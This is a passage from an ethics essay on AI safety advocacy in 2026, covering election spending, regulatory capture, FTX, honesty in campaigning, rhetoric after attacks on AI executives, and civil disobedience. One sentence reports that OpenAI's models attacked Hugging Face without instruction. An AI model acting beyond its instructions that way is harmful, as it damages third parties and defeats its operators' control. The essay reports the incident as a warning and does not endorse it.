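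He thought that many readers were hoping politicians would change their minds on their own after a frightening demonstration or a wave of job losses. He countered with examples of policies that stalled for years despite public support. Most Americans have wanted legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still forbids it. Since 1999, more Americans have favoured ending the Cuban embargo than keeping it, but it is still in place. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned chrysotile asbestos only in 2024, long after scientists knew it caused cancer.

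The examples show that popularity isn't enough in Washington, but not that only elections work. The EPA did ban most asbestos products in 1989, though a federal court threw out most of that ban two years later. Marijuana's supporters won in state after state while they were losing in Congress.

Kuperman also argued that opponents of regulation will organise whether or not its supporters do. He was right, although he wrote of pledges worth billions and the main anti-regulation group went on to spend tens of millions. He proposed that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for much AI safety work, run for president. One commenter preferred a 10% chance of persuading whichever ordinary candidate wins to a 1% chance of electing someone already convinced of the danger from AI. Kuperman answered that people can try both, and that few politicians will care until they see that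 voters do.

The American system also favours people who oppose new laws. A federal bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* pointed out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it. People who want AI regulation therefore need more power than people who want to prevent it. That is a good reason for them to organise, but it doesn't settle which methods they may use.

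### Election spending in 2026

Much of the fight over AI in the midterm elections of November 2026 ran through super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. There were two main networks, and NDTV Profit reported these totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter safeguards |
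| Prominent backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and other AI safety donors |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a narrower count, limited to House and Senate races. It cites an independent tracker that puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 seats.

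Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the group backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used election filings and race ratings to calculate that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

The contested races are more informative. In June, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite this advantage of nearly two to one, he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and had broadly similar views on AI.

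Leading the Future may instead have been trying to deter legislators from regulating AI. Sledge says the model for these groups is a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured unwelcome regulations. If this works, even legislators who never face an attack advert will hesitate to write an AI bill.

The industry's spending partly backfired in this case. A week after the New York vote, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First's non-profit arm had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at that spending. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

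In November, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, by Stan's figures (NDTV Profit reported $4.1 million). She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Democrats did well almost everywhere, so it would be a mistake to read too much into her defeat. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race.

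Donors also could not rely on the winners they had backed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and campaign spending seems to have had limited success against such a widely held view. Spending may well have more influence on legislative committees, where few voters are watching and a small amendment can make a bill ineffective.

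### Staff, laws and letters

Philanthropists also pay for expertise inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), places fellows who know about AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In 2023 *Politico* reported on these placements. It also reported that the RAND think tank, which had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

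Congress has few technical staff, and a scientific society has been placing scientists there as fellows since 1973 without much complaint. A fellow who explains how an AI model works is doing what a good civil servant would do. But if one foundation chooses and pays for most of the experts on a subject, legislators may mistake its assumptions for the field's consensus.

AI companies back laws too. In 2024 Anthropic gave qualified support to a California safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, which OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed. A year later Anthropic endorsed Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, which became law. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Wiener has now won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

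Employees of AI companies can seek influence at less expense by publishing open letters, as they did with *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. These letters don't force anyone to act, but they carry weight because the signatories have inside knowledge and are hard to replace. Brockman's cancelled donation suggests that staff can change what their bosses do, at least when the company's reputation is at stake. Many employees hold shares in their employers, so they aren't neutral, but asking an employer to slow down usually goes against their financial interest.

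### Do the companies write their own rules?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal and that industries seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules often have two kinds of supporters, whom he called Baptists and bootleggers. Both want bars closed on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sell illegal alcohol.

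PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reported critics' charge that Anthropic wants regulation to hinder its competitors, and the company's reply that its concern is genuine. Outsiders can't determine what its executives really want, and both motives may be present, so it's more useful to ask who would bear the cost of each rule.

SB 53 does fairly well on that test, because its main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, not on start-ups. Anthropic (2026) has since called for independent testing, civil penalties and a government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Those rules would bind Anthropic itself, though a rich company can comply more easily than a poor one. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against rivals who train their models on the outputs of American ones. These may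 be good policies, but they would protect Anthropic's sales even if they made no one safer.

An industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and its donors have invested in the companies that the stricter states regulate. So the objection applies to both camps, and it doesn't show that AI should go unregulated, because part of the industry is spending money to bring that about.

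### A few rich donors

Even a rule that serves the public may have been adopted unfairly. Democracy gives each adult one vote, but Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, an amount most voters can't afford.

Safety donors usually defend their spending by saying they are only balancing the other side. This is partly reasonable, since Bores would have had little help against $8 million of attacks if the donors had held back. But balance between two groups of rich donors still leaves out everyone else. NDTV Profit described both alliances as "unabashed promoters of AI", and voters who want superintelligence banned might not feel that either represents them.

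Voters can discount a message if they know who paid for it, so secrecy makes the problem worse. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a digest of the rest of Sledge's article, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network didn't respond to Sledge's request for comment, and no ruling has been reported.

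Anthropic was much more open about its own gifts of $40 million to Public First Action. It announced them and barred the group from using them to influence elections. Still, CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* noted that the group also supports two committees that give money to candidates. If the group would have paid for public education anyway, a gift reserved for education frees other money for those committees.

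### FTX

The worst case of political money in this field involved Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. He said he was getting rich in order to give the money away, much of it to reduce existential risks.

He was among the largest US donors in the 2022 elections, with disclosed gifts of about $40 million, mostly to Democrats and their allies. A super PAC he funded spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who campaigned on preventing pandemics. Flynn lost his primary by a wide margin, and local voters seem to have resented the money.

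FTX collapsed that November, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Prosecutors said that more than $100 million of it had gone into political contributions, some made in the names of two colleagues to conceal that Bankman-Fried was funding both parties. Both colleagues pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it, but a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. He is serving 25 years.

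After FTX went bankrupt, its managers asked politicians to return Sam Bankman-Fried's donations. The staff of his charitable fund resigned, and grantees who had hired people because the fund had promised them money had to find other funding or close. For years afterwards, opponents of AI regulation could discredit its supporters by mentioning his name.

The evidence is mixed on how much Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics contributed to his fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" held up within utilitarianism. He once told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep taking it. But many people commit fraud without any philosophical motive, and after FTX collapsed he told a journalist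 that much of his talk about ethics had been a game people play to be liked.

So the case is weak evidence that longtermism makes people steal, but better evidence that people who benefit from money may not check where it came from. They had little reason to ask, and believing that the fate of humanity depended on the money would have discouraged them further. The good he meant to do could not have excused the theft, because the depositors had never agreed to fund it.

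### Rule by people with unusual values

A year before FTX collapsed, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field, the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021) they argued that one school of thought dominated the field, combining longtermism, utilitarianism and the hope that technology will transform humanity. Few people hold those views, and Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic for such a small, unrepresentative group to define which risks matter for everyone. They also thought it dangerous, because people who expect the end of the world may accept extreme measures such as mass surveillance. They wanted a more diverse group of researchers and more public deliberation. They later wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of upsetting funders.

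People do not need unusual values to want to avoid extinction. In 2026 the public also wanted more regulation than Congress had passed, so donors who funded efforts to regulate AI were pushing policy towards majority opinion. These points answer much of the objection about unusual values when the policy is testing or transparency, but less of it when the policy requires large sacrifices. A long halt to AI research might delay cures for people who are now ill, and how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth depends on the values on which this group differs from most people. Experts can estimate the risk, but neither they nor the AI companies have special standing to decide how much of it other people should bear.

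### Does seeking power provoke resistance?

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticised the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. They raise large sums, seek influence with governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who share their worries and try to keep some research secret. He thought they did this more than most advocacy groups because they judge actions by their consequences, feel great urgency and concentrate on elites.

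Ngo argued that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, and that this is sensible because outsiders can't check anyone's motives and those who want power for selfish reasons also claim to want it for good ones. As examples of this resistance, he cited hostile press campaigns, criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He argued that a movement that feels it must ensure a good outcome will try to control other people, meet resistance, grow more worried and try to control them more. He advised such a movement to inform the public, guard against concentrations of power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already agree with it.

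Several objections have some force. Nobody has measured whether AI safety groups seek more power than, say, environmental organisations or business lobbies. Asking a government to regulate AI doesn't put the person asking in charge, although the regulator would need experts, and many of them would come from the same circle. AI companies also seek far more power than their critics do, and Ngo disclosed that he was working for one when he wrote. He anticipated this last objection, arguing that people already take companies' ambitions into account.

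The midterms fit his account only in part. Leading the Future drew the sharpest backlash, although Public First reported spending more, so the public's reaction seems to depend on the cause as well as on the amount of power. In a later review posted under the essay, the reviewer objected that AI will become a partisan issue as it becomes a bigger one in American politics, however cooperatively safety advocates behave.

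By 2026 Ngo thought that AI companies had "captured" the safety community, and that its members kept quiet to stay close to power. In *What just happened?* (2026) he traced how researchers who wanted to make AI safe helped build the methods behind ChatGPT. He concluded that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power. He included himself, and recalled that fear of offending OpenAI's executives had governed much of what he did there.

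The two arguments are compatible. In both, gathering influence for later use changes how people behave. A quiet senior position brings far more power and far less conflict than publicly criticizing a company. He can't show how things would have gone if every worried researcher had stayed outside.

### Allies with other reasons

A broad coalition answers some of these complaints, because a movement of millions is harder to mistake for a clique. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for building coalitions against powerful AI companies instead of promoting a few "value-aligned" people. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026), by the founder of the group Sapiens First, urged safety advocates to join the populist revolt against AI and accept some "ideological discomfort".

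By Stan's count, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. People who dislike the noise and people who fear extinction can legitimately cast the same vote. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such bargains incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and most laws pass that way.

In practice, the allies may want different things once they start winning. A town that keeps a data centre out has solved its own problem, but the developer can build in the next county and train the same model there. Quieter fans and cheaper electricity might satisfy many of the neighbours but would do nothing about superintelligence. The alliance also risks making the cause partisan. Democrats won in 2026 by running against technology billionaires, but a bill that needs 60 senators will almost certainly need Republican votes.

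A coalition wrongs its members if it holds together only because some of them don't know what the others want. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argued that campaigners who hide their fear of extinction behind talk of jobs or water are being dishonest and will be found out. A safety advocate can ethically march with a laid-off illustrator if the illustrator knows why the advocate is there. Both are also responsible for their choice of allies, and should break with any who shoot at a councilman's door.

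### Accidents and unrest as levers

Two academic proposals would go further and make use of harm itself. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) that work to prevent AI accidents might increase existential risk, because people are unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI research until they have seen AI do serious damage. They argued that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win the ban.

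Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make an AI accident more likely in order to bring about a ban. Doing so raises some people's risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that it would work, because companies will describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a huge one may come too late. A dangerous system might behave well until it is strong enough not to have to, so there would be no warning.

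Whether "letting accidents happen" is legitimate depends largely on what the phrase covers. Campaigners do nothing wrong by citing an accident that nobody could have prevented, and safety laws have often followed disasters in this way. An engineer who notices a fault and says nothing, because a few deaths would help the cause, uses those people as a means to a political end. Choosing to work on a ban instead of accident prevention falls between these cases, and is probably acceptable if the person has no special duty to prevent the accident.

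Events have also weakened the case for waiting. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, even though many people were working hard to prevent such incidents. Clear warnings like this one have alarmed voters, but no ban on advanced AI research has followed.

Sterri and Skjelbred would use unemployment instead. They argue that if AI replaces workers quickly enough, angry labour movements around the world could force governments to ban frontier research, which would protect humanity from extinction as a side effect. If replacement were slow, people would find other work or blame themselves, and governments could placate them with small concessions. In their words, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". So in the short run safety advocates might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that cushion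 it, such as labour protections or a basic income.

They acknowledge that mass unemployment could supply skilled recruits for people who want to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power and raise the risk of war. They call the strategy "ethically dubious" but consider it better than using accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines, and automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

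That comparison leaves out why society allows firms to automate. A firm does this to make production cheaper, and the harm to its workers is a side effect that decent governments try to soften. Someone who opposes a basic income so that unemployed people will be desperate enough to riot needs them to suffer for the plan to work. Most people who aren't consequentialists think the difference between needing harm and causing it as a side effect matters a great deal morally. Even a consequentialist should hesitate, because the suffering would be certain but might not bring about the ban.

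The plan also depends on secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that nobody could credibly lead a workers' revolt after helping to cause the layoffs, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organised the workers who lost their jobs. They leave open whether this could be kept from the public, and the plan would fail if it couldn't. In any case, the public turned against AI in 2026 without anybody having to deliberately make unemployment worse.

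### Tests that apply to both sides

Kant proposed in 1795 that a political plan is unjust if it could succeed only by staying secret from the people it affects. This is a good place to start, and a few more questions can go with it:

1. Could those behind the plan explain it in public, including who pays, without wrecking it?
2. Did the money and information behind it come from people who gave them willingly?
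3. Would those behind it accept the same rule, or the same tactic, in their opponents' hands?
4. Would the plan still work if nobody suffered in order to make it work?
5. Could the losers reopen the question later?

The first question rules out the unemployment plan and, if the watchdog is right, the Delaware corporations. It allows paid policy fellows whose offices disclose who funds them. FTX's donations fail the second question, whatever their purpose. The third is awkward for both networks in the Bores race, since each would object strongly if a rival spent millions to end an ally's career. This suggests that both should support limits on such spending, though it doesn't make the spending illegitimate under present American law.

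The last question is the hardest for people who want AI stopped. An ordinary statute poses little difficulty, because the next Congress can repeal it. A ban meant to last for decades and backed by a treaty would be harder to undo, and later majorities might resent it. But governments can withdraw from treaties, and research that has stopped can start again. If the fears about superintelligence are right, a company that builds one will have made a decision without consulting voters that nobody may be able to reverse.

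## What may advocates say, and what must they disclose?

Campaigners who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence seldom ask a senator's staff for one. They ask for safety tests or a duty to report accidents, which have some chance of becoming law. If their request would fail once the staff learned that they wanted a ban, it breaks Kant's rule against plans that depend on secrecy. Since the attack on Altman's home, campaigners have also faced complaints that they state their beliefs too starkly and that a listener acted on them.

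### Moderation or concealment?

Leahy and Alfour (2023) write in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that they repeatedly heard the same argument in private from people who work on AI safety. These people said that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence would be best but was politically impossible, and that anyone who asked for it would look extreme and lose influence over the measures that were possible. They concluded that it was better to be tactical, while avoiding outright lies.

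Leahy and Alfour, co-founders of the London AI company Conjecture, replied that "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. They thought many safety researchers loudly praised these policies but did not say they wanted the whole AI race to stop. When Leahy and Alfour argued for a halt, people told them that most AI safety experts disagreed. They argued that each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next to speak, and that together these people created the climate of opinion they blamed for their silence.

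One commenter on the essay, who had interviewed people in AI policy for a grant evaluation, made a decent case for moderation by describing a problem called "poisoning the well". For example, some keen newcomers meet congressional staff and propose a licensing scheme, but show that they don't know how Congress works. When a respected think tank proposes something similar six months later, the staff remember it as the newcomers' silly idea. Officials have little time and judge many proposals by who is attached to them. The commenter thought the effect was real, though the evidence was mostly conversations and a second-hand story about someone who lost credibility in Washington by talking openly about an AI takeover.

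An advocate may also actually prefer the modest proposal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave rough estimates that he said he had not thought through carefully. He put the chance of catastrophe at 35%, or 25% if a presidential order paused the training of larger models, 5% with a well-designed regulatory agency, and 3% with a strong international halt lasting ten years or more. Someone with those estimates can campaign for the agency without hiding much. Greenblatt added that nobody calls it lying when people argue for cuts in nuclear arsenals without mentioning that world peace would be better.

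Leahy and Alfour's essay is weakest where they accuse particular people of bad faith. They wrote that the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop the scaling policies. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that the risk would be lower if everyone could agree to build AI later and more slowly. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, objected that discussion becomes impossible once people treat an opponent's words as a calculated move. It was also a stretch to say that people who kept quiet to gain influence were lying "for personal gain" if they wanted that influence to save everybody's lives.

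But the collective part of their argument is strong. If fifty experts each decide that a legislator isn't ready to hear about extinction, the legislator will reasonably conclude that experts aren't worried about it. A government that has heard only about biological weapons might also pass laws that do little about superintelligence, such as requiring AI models to refuse questions about viruses and laboratories to screen orders for DNA. Moderation was easier to defend in 2023, before the heads of AI companies had made the subject so familiar.

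### Lying, emphasis and audience

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. An advocate who wants a ban and tells a senator "we have no wish to stop AI" is lying, however good the cause. If the same advocate talks only about testing because the bill is about testing, they are being selective, as everyone in politics is. Leahy and Alfour's definition is too broad because it counts both as lying. One commenter remarked that he takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so most people he meets have a false belief about him, but nobody would call him a liar.

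Leaving out a fact deceives listeners mainly when they need it to judge the request. A senator can assess a testing bill by its contents. But if campaigners want a register of large computing centres mainly so that a later government can shut them down, they should tell the senator. Similarly, people who collect signatures for a treaty on a global halt should say that somebody would have to enforce it, and how. Yudkowsky did say so, and as a result critics have misquoted him ever since as wanting to bomb data centres.

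Advocates have much less room for selective emphasis when they are asked a direct question. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, how much risk artificial general intelligence posed. Matheny said that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question, then moved on to audits and supply chains. One commenter, relying on his own impression of Matheny's views, thought the answer would mislead people about what experts believe. Another thought it was a bit much to call "I don't know" a lie. The second commenter seems right, since nobody does know, and Matheny's private estimate, if he had one, isn't on record. But a witness who would give a friend an estimate of "about 20%" should give the senator the same estimate.

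Advocates may also fit their arguments to their audience, talking to parents about children and to generals about losing control of weapons. A good test is whether each audience could hear what the other was told without feeling deceived. Campaigners would fail this test if they told a data centre's neighbours that they only wanted quieter fans, but told donors that they wanted the industry closed.

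Listeners also have an interest in knowing who is speaking. In October 2023 the group Control AI sent a truck round Parliament Square in London showing a video of Christiano estimating the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. Its website was anonymous at first but later named its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. One commenter defended anonymous political speech because it protects people from retaliation. That is a good reason for a junior employee to stay anonymous, but a weaker one for a campaign with enough money to target an opponent with a video truck.

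### Overstating the danger

Exaggeration also deceives people, and campaigners find it easier to forgive. Stop AI uses the slogan "AI will kill us all". Someone who chants it but puts the chance at 10% overstates their belief roughly tenfold. Most passers-by discount slogans, but some don't, and the difference between a small chance and near-certainty matters a great deal to anyone considering drastic action, as the earlier sums about attacking a facility showed.

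False precision is also risky. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI's first website warned of doom from any model whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The group later dropped the claim, and developers have since trained dozens of models with over a hundred times as much computing. A warning about risk isn't false just because the disaster didn't happen, but campaigners who publish an exact danger threshold with little evidence for it give their critics an easy example.

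Yudkowsky's case is different because he believes what he says. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a partisan attack on him from Garry's List, quoted his sentence that everyone's death is "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI under present conditions, and glossed it as "Not probably. Not maybe." But "most likely" expresses a probability, and the claim applies only if someone builds such AI under those conditions. People who sincerely hold extreme views may state them, but they must also state the conditions attached and should acknowledge that many well-informed people disagree.

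### The charge after the attack

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, argued in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence. She had been making this charge since 2024. She accepted that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, had never advocated violence, but complained that Elmore and others kept "raising the stakes". The Straits Times reported that Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the rhetoric of the "pause/stop crowd" was out of control and had always had the potential to cause violence.

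Lehane's version was milder than the headlines suggested. He said that the "doomers" have a dark view of humanity, but Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, reported that he also criticised the optimists who promise everyone a beachside home and time to paint watercolours. Wolfe, his colleague at OpenAI, agreed that the violence was unjustified and that a few bad actors might have encouraged it. But in The News' *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, Wolfe argued that the company should earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight.

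Yudkowsky replied that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, and do, but can't always succeed because some people in any population are mentally ill. If critics had to drop any subject that might provoke an unstable person, nobody could discuss the largest dangers. He also pointed out that how dangerous a machine is doesn't depend on what somebody might do after hearing about it. Some people who attacked him wrongly inferred that extinction can't be a real prospect because, if it were, it might justify violence. Some supporters of faster AI had also been taunting worried people for not being violent, which seems at least as likely as a warning to provoke an attack.

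Others put some of the blame on the industry. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that he and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* called those warnings partly a sales tactic. Researchers also worry about companies that present AI as unstoppable, and *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reported that such talk can create a sense of desperation. A person who hears that AI will take their job however anyone votes has less reason to vote.

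### What links warnings to attacks?

Moreno-Gama is the only person in the 2025 and 2026 cases who allegedly attacked someone's home out of fear of extinction, so much of the argument rests on his case. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, an opinion piece, described him as a self-styled "curious internet nerd" who became a "crusader" after reading critics of AI such as Yudkowsky. His language hardened, and in December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's forum that it was "time to actually act". This is reasonable evidence that he took his subject and vocabulary from warnings about AI.

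It is much weaker evidence that they made him violent. His lawyer and his parents say he was having a severe mental health crisis, and a person in that state might have fixated on something else. He had also said on a podcast that people must exhaust peaceful means first. His document quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. If reading someone's words before an attack were enough to assign blame, Amodei would share the blame with his company's critics.

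Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, proposed a more general mechanism, in which people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and become readier to support extreme acts. Kirchner once told an interviewer something similar, that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. But Abrams also cited a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anybody, so the belief alone does very little to predict violence.

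In survey experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors in political messages, such as "fighting" for a cause, raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. He measured attitudes rather than attacks, and he didn't test warnings about AI. Still, the finding suggests that campaigners can reduce the risk of violence by changing their wording while still warning about AI. Weiss-Blatt and Abrams rely on cases and plausible mechanisms rather than experiments, so they can't say how many attacks, if any, gentler language would have prevented.

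Gentler talk about extinction would not address the other grievances. The two men who carried out a deadly attack on a San Diego mosque complained in their manifesto about AI-generated "slop", according to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*. As a remedy, Abrams (2026) proposed in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that politicians respond to public concerns about AI. She criticised the police for monitoring local opponents of data centres as a possible security threat.

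### Incitement in American law

American law protects nearly all of this speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that "revengeance" against the government might become necessary. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or law-breaking only if the speech is aimed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A state could therefore punish someone who urges an angry crowd outside a house to burn it down, but almost certainly not someone who writes that somebody ought to burn it down one day.

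The Court applied similar reasoning to a civil lawsuit in 1982. Charles Evers, a civil rights leader in Mississippi, had told a meeting that people who violated a boycott of white merchants would have their necks broken. Some violence occurred, but weeks or months after his speeches, and the Court refused to make him pay for the merchants' losses.

A sincere warning of extinction falls well short of this line. It doesn't advocate a crime, and a listener who turns to violence must also believe that violence would help and is permissible. Even much uglier speech is probably protected. In 2024 Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other co-founder, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many of them would be shot. The remark is vile, but he didn't urge anyone to act at a particular time. The First Amendment does not protect serious threats against particular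 people, asking someone to commit a crime, or helping them plan it.

### What advocates still owe

Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, distinguished causing an attack from being legally or morally responsible for it. He thought that neither Yudkowsky nor OpenAI's president was morally responsible for an attack that neither wanted, but that it is fair to ask which words make attacks more likely, so that conscientious people can choose better ones. This is sensible, but it excuses speakers a little too readily. Speakers are careless if they know that frightened and unstable people are listening and don't make their point more safely when they could do so without losing anything important.

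Reichstadter said of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." There is no evidence that its staff want this, and the claim turns a dispute about recklessness into one about self-defence. "Their product could kill you" conveys the danger without inventing a motive. Advocates should also give reasons when they disown violence. A podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner publicly begged him not to hurt anyone, and said that violence would fail and damage the movement. That argument may have been the most likely to persuade him. But if advocates object only on tactical grounds, listeners may look for more effective forms of violence, so advocates should also say that the victim would be wronged.

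Both groups had rules before the attack, and neither permits even jokes about violence. PauseAI says Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages over two years, none with an explicit call to violence. Elmore vets her volunteers, and she had earlier expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law. Garry's List alleges that PauseAI gave Moreno-Gama six community roles, that its moderators once deleted another member's warning about violent talk, and that it deleted Moreno-Gama's messages after the attack. Nobody has independently confirmed these allegations. A "role" on a Discord forum can be little more than a label, so the first allegation may be compatible with PauseAI's statement that he had no official position. Ignoring a member's warning would be a serious failure. Deleting an attacker's posts is defensible only if the police get a copy.

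Stop AI did more than most groups would when Kirchner turned on a colleague. It expelled him, went to the police and cut off his access to its money. Its leaders met him the same day and didn't think he posed an immediate threat. When they found his home unlocked and empty, they alerted the security staff of the major AI companies and published a warning that named him. As a result, the group lost a founder and got a great deal of bad publicity just as several of its members were facing trial.

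The duty is less clear when a stranger only asks whether talking about violence would get him banned, as Moreno-Gama did on Stop AI's forum. A ban keeps such talk away from other members, but it also sends the person somewhere with laxer moderators, or none. The question wasn't a threat, and if moderators reported every remark like it, the police would start ignoring their reports. A moderator could still have asked him privately why he wanted to know.

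## When are civil disobedience and sabotage justified?

Stop AI forbids its members to advocate violence, but some of them break the law on its behalf. Chaining a door shut is a much less serious offence than throwing a firebomb, but it still keeps people out of a building they are entitled to use, so protesters who do it need a justification that marchers don't.

### Rawls, Delmas and the chained door

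The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as public, non-violent and conscientious law-breaking, usually meant to change a law or a government policy. In his view, protesters appeal to principles of justice that the majority already holds, and they show respect for the legal system as a whole by acting openly and accepting punishment. Rawls thought that for civil disobedience to be justified, the injustice had to be serious and clear, and ordinary political appeals should already have failed. He also asked protesters to consider what would happen if every group with an equally good complaint did the same.

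The blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025 fits most of what Rawls said about how civil disobedience should be carried out. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's statement, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the activists sat in front of the door until police cited them and cut the chain. District Attorney Jenkins made a remark about public safety, but her office's statement mentions no injury or particular danger, although a chained exit could be dangerous in a fire. It was a Saturday, so the chain probably kept few people from working.

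Kaufmyn's plea of not guilty is consistent with Rawls's requirement that protesters submit to the legal process, since defending oneself in court is part of that process. Before the trial she said she was "willing to accept the consequences", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported an incident that fits Rawls less well, in which police arrested a Stop AI member for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

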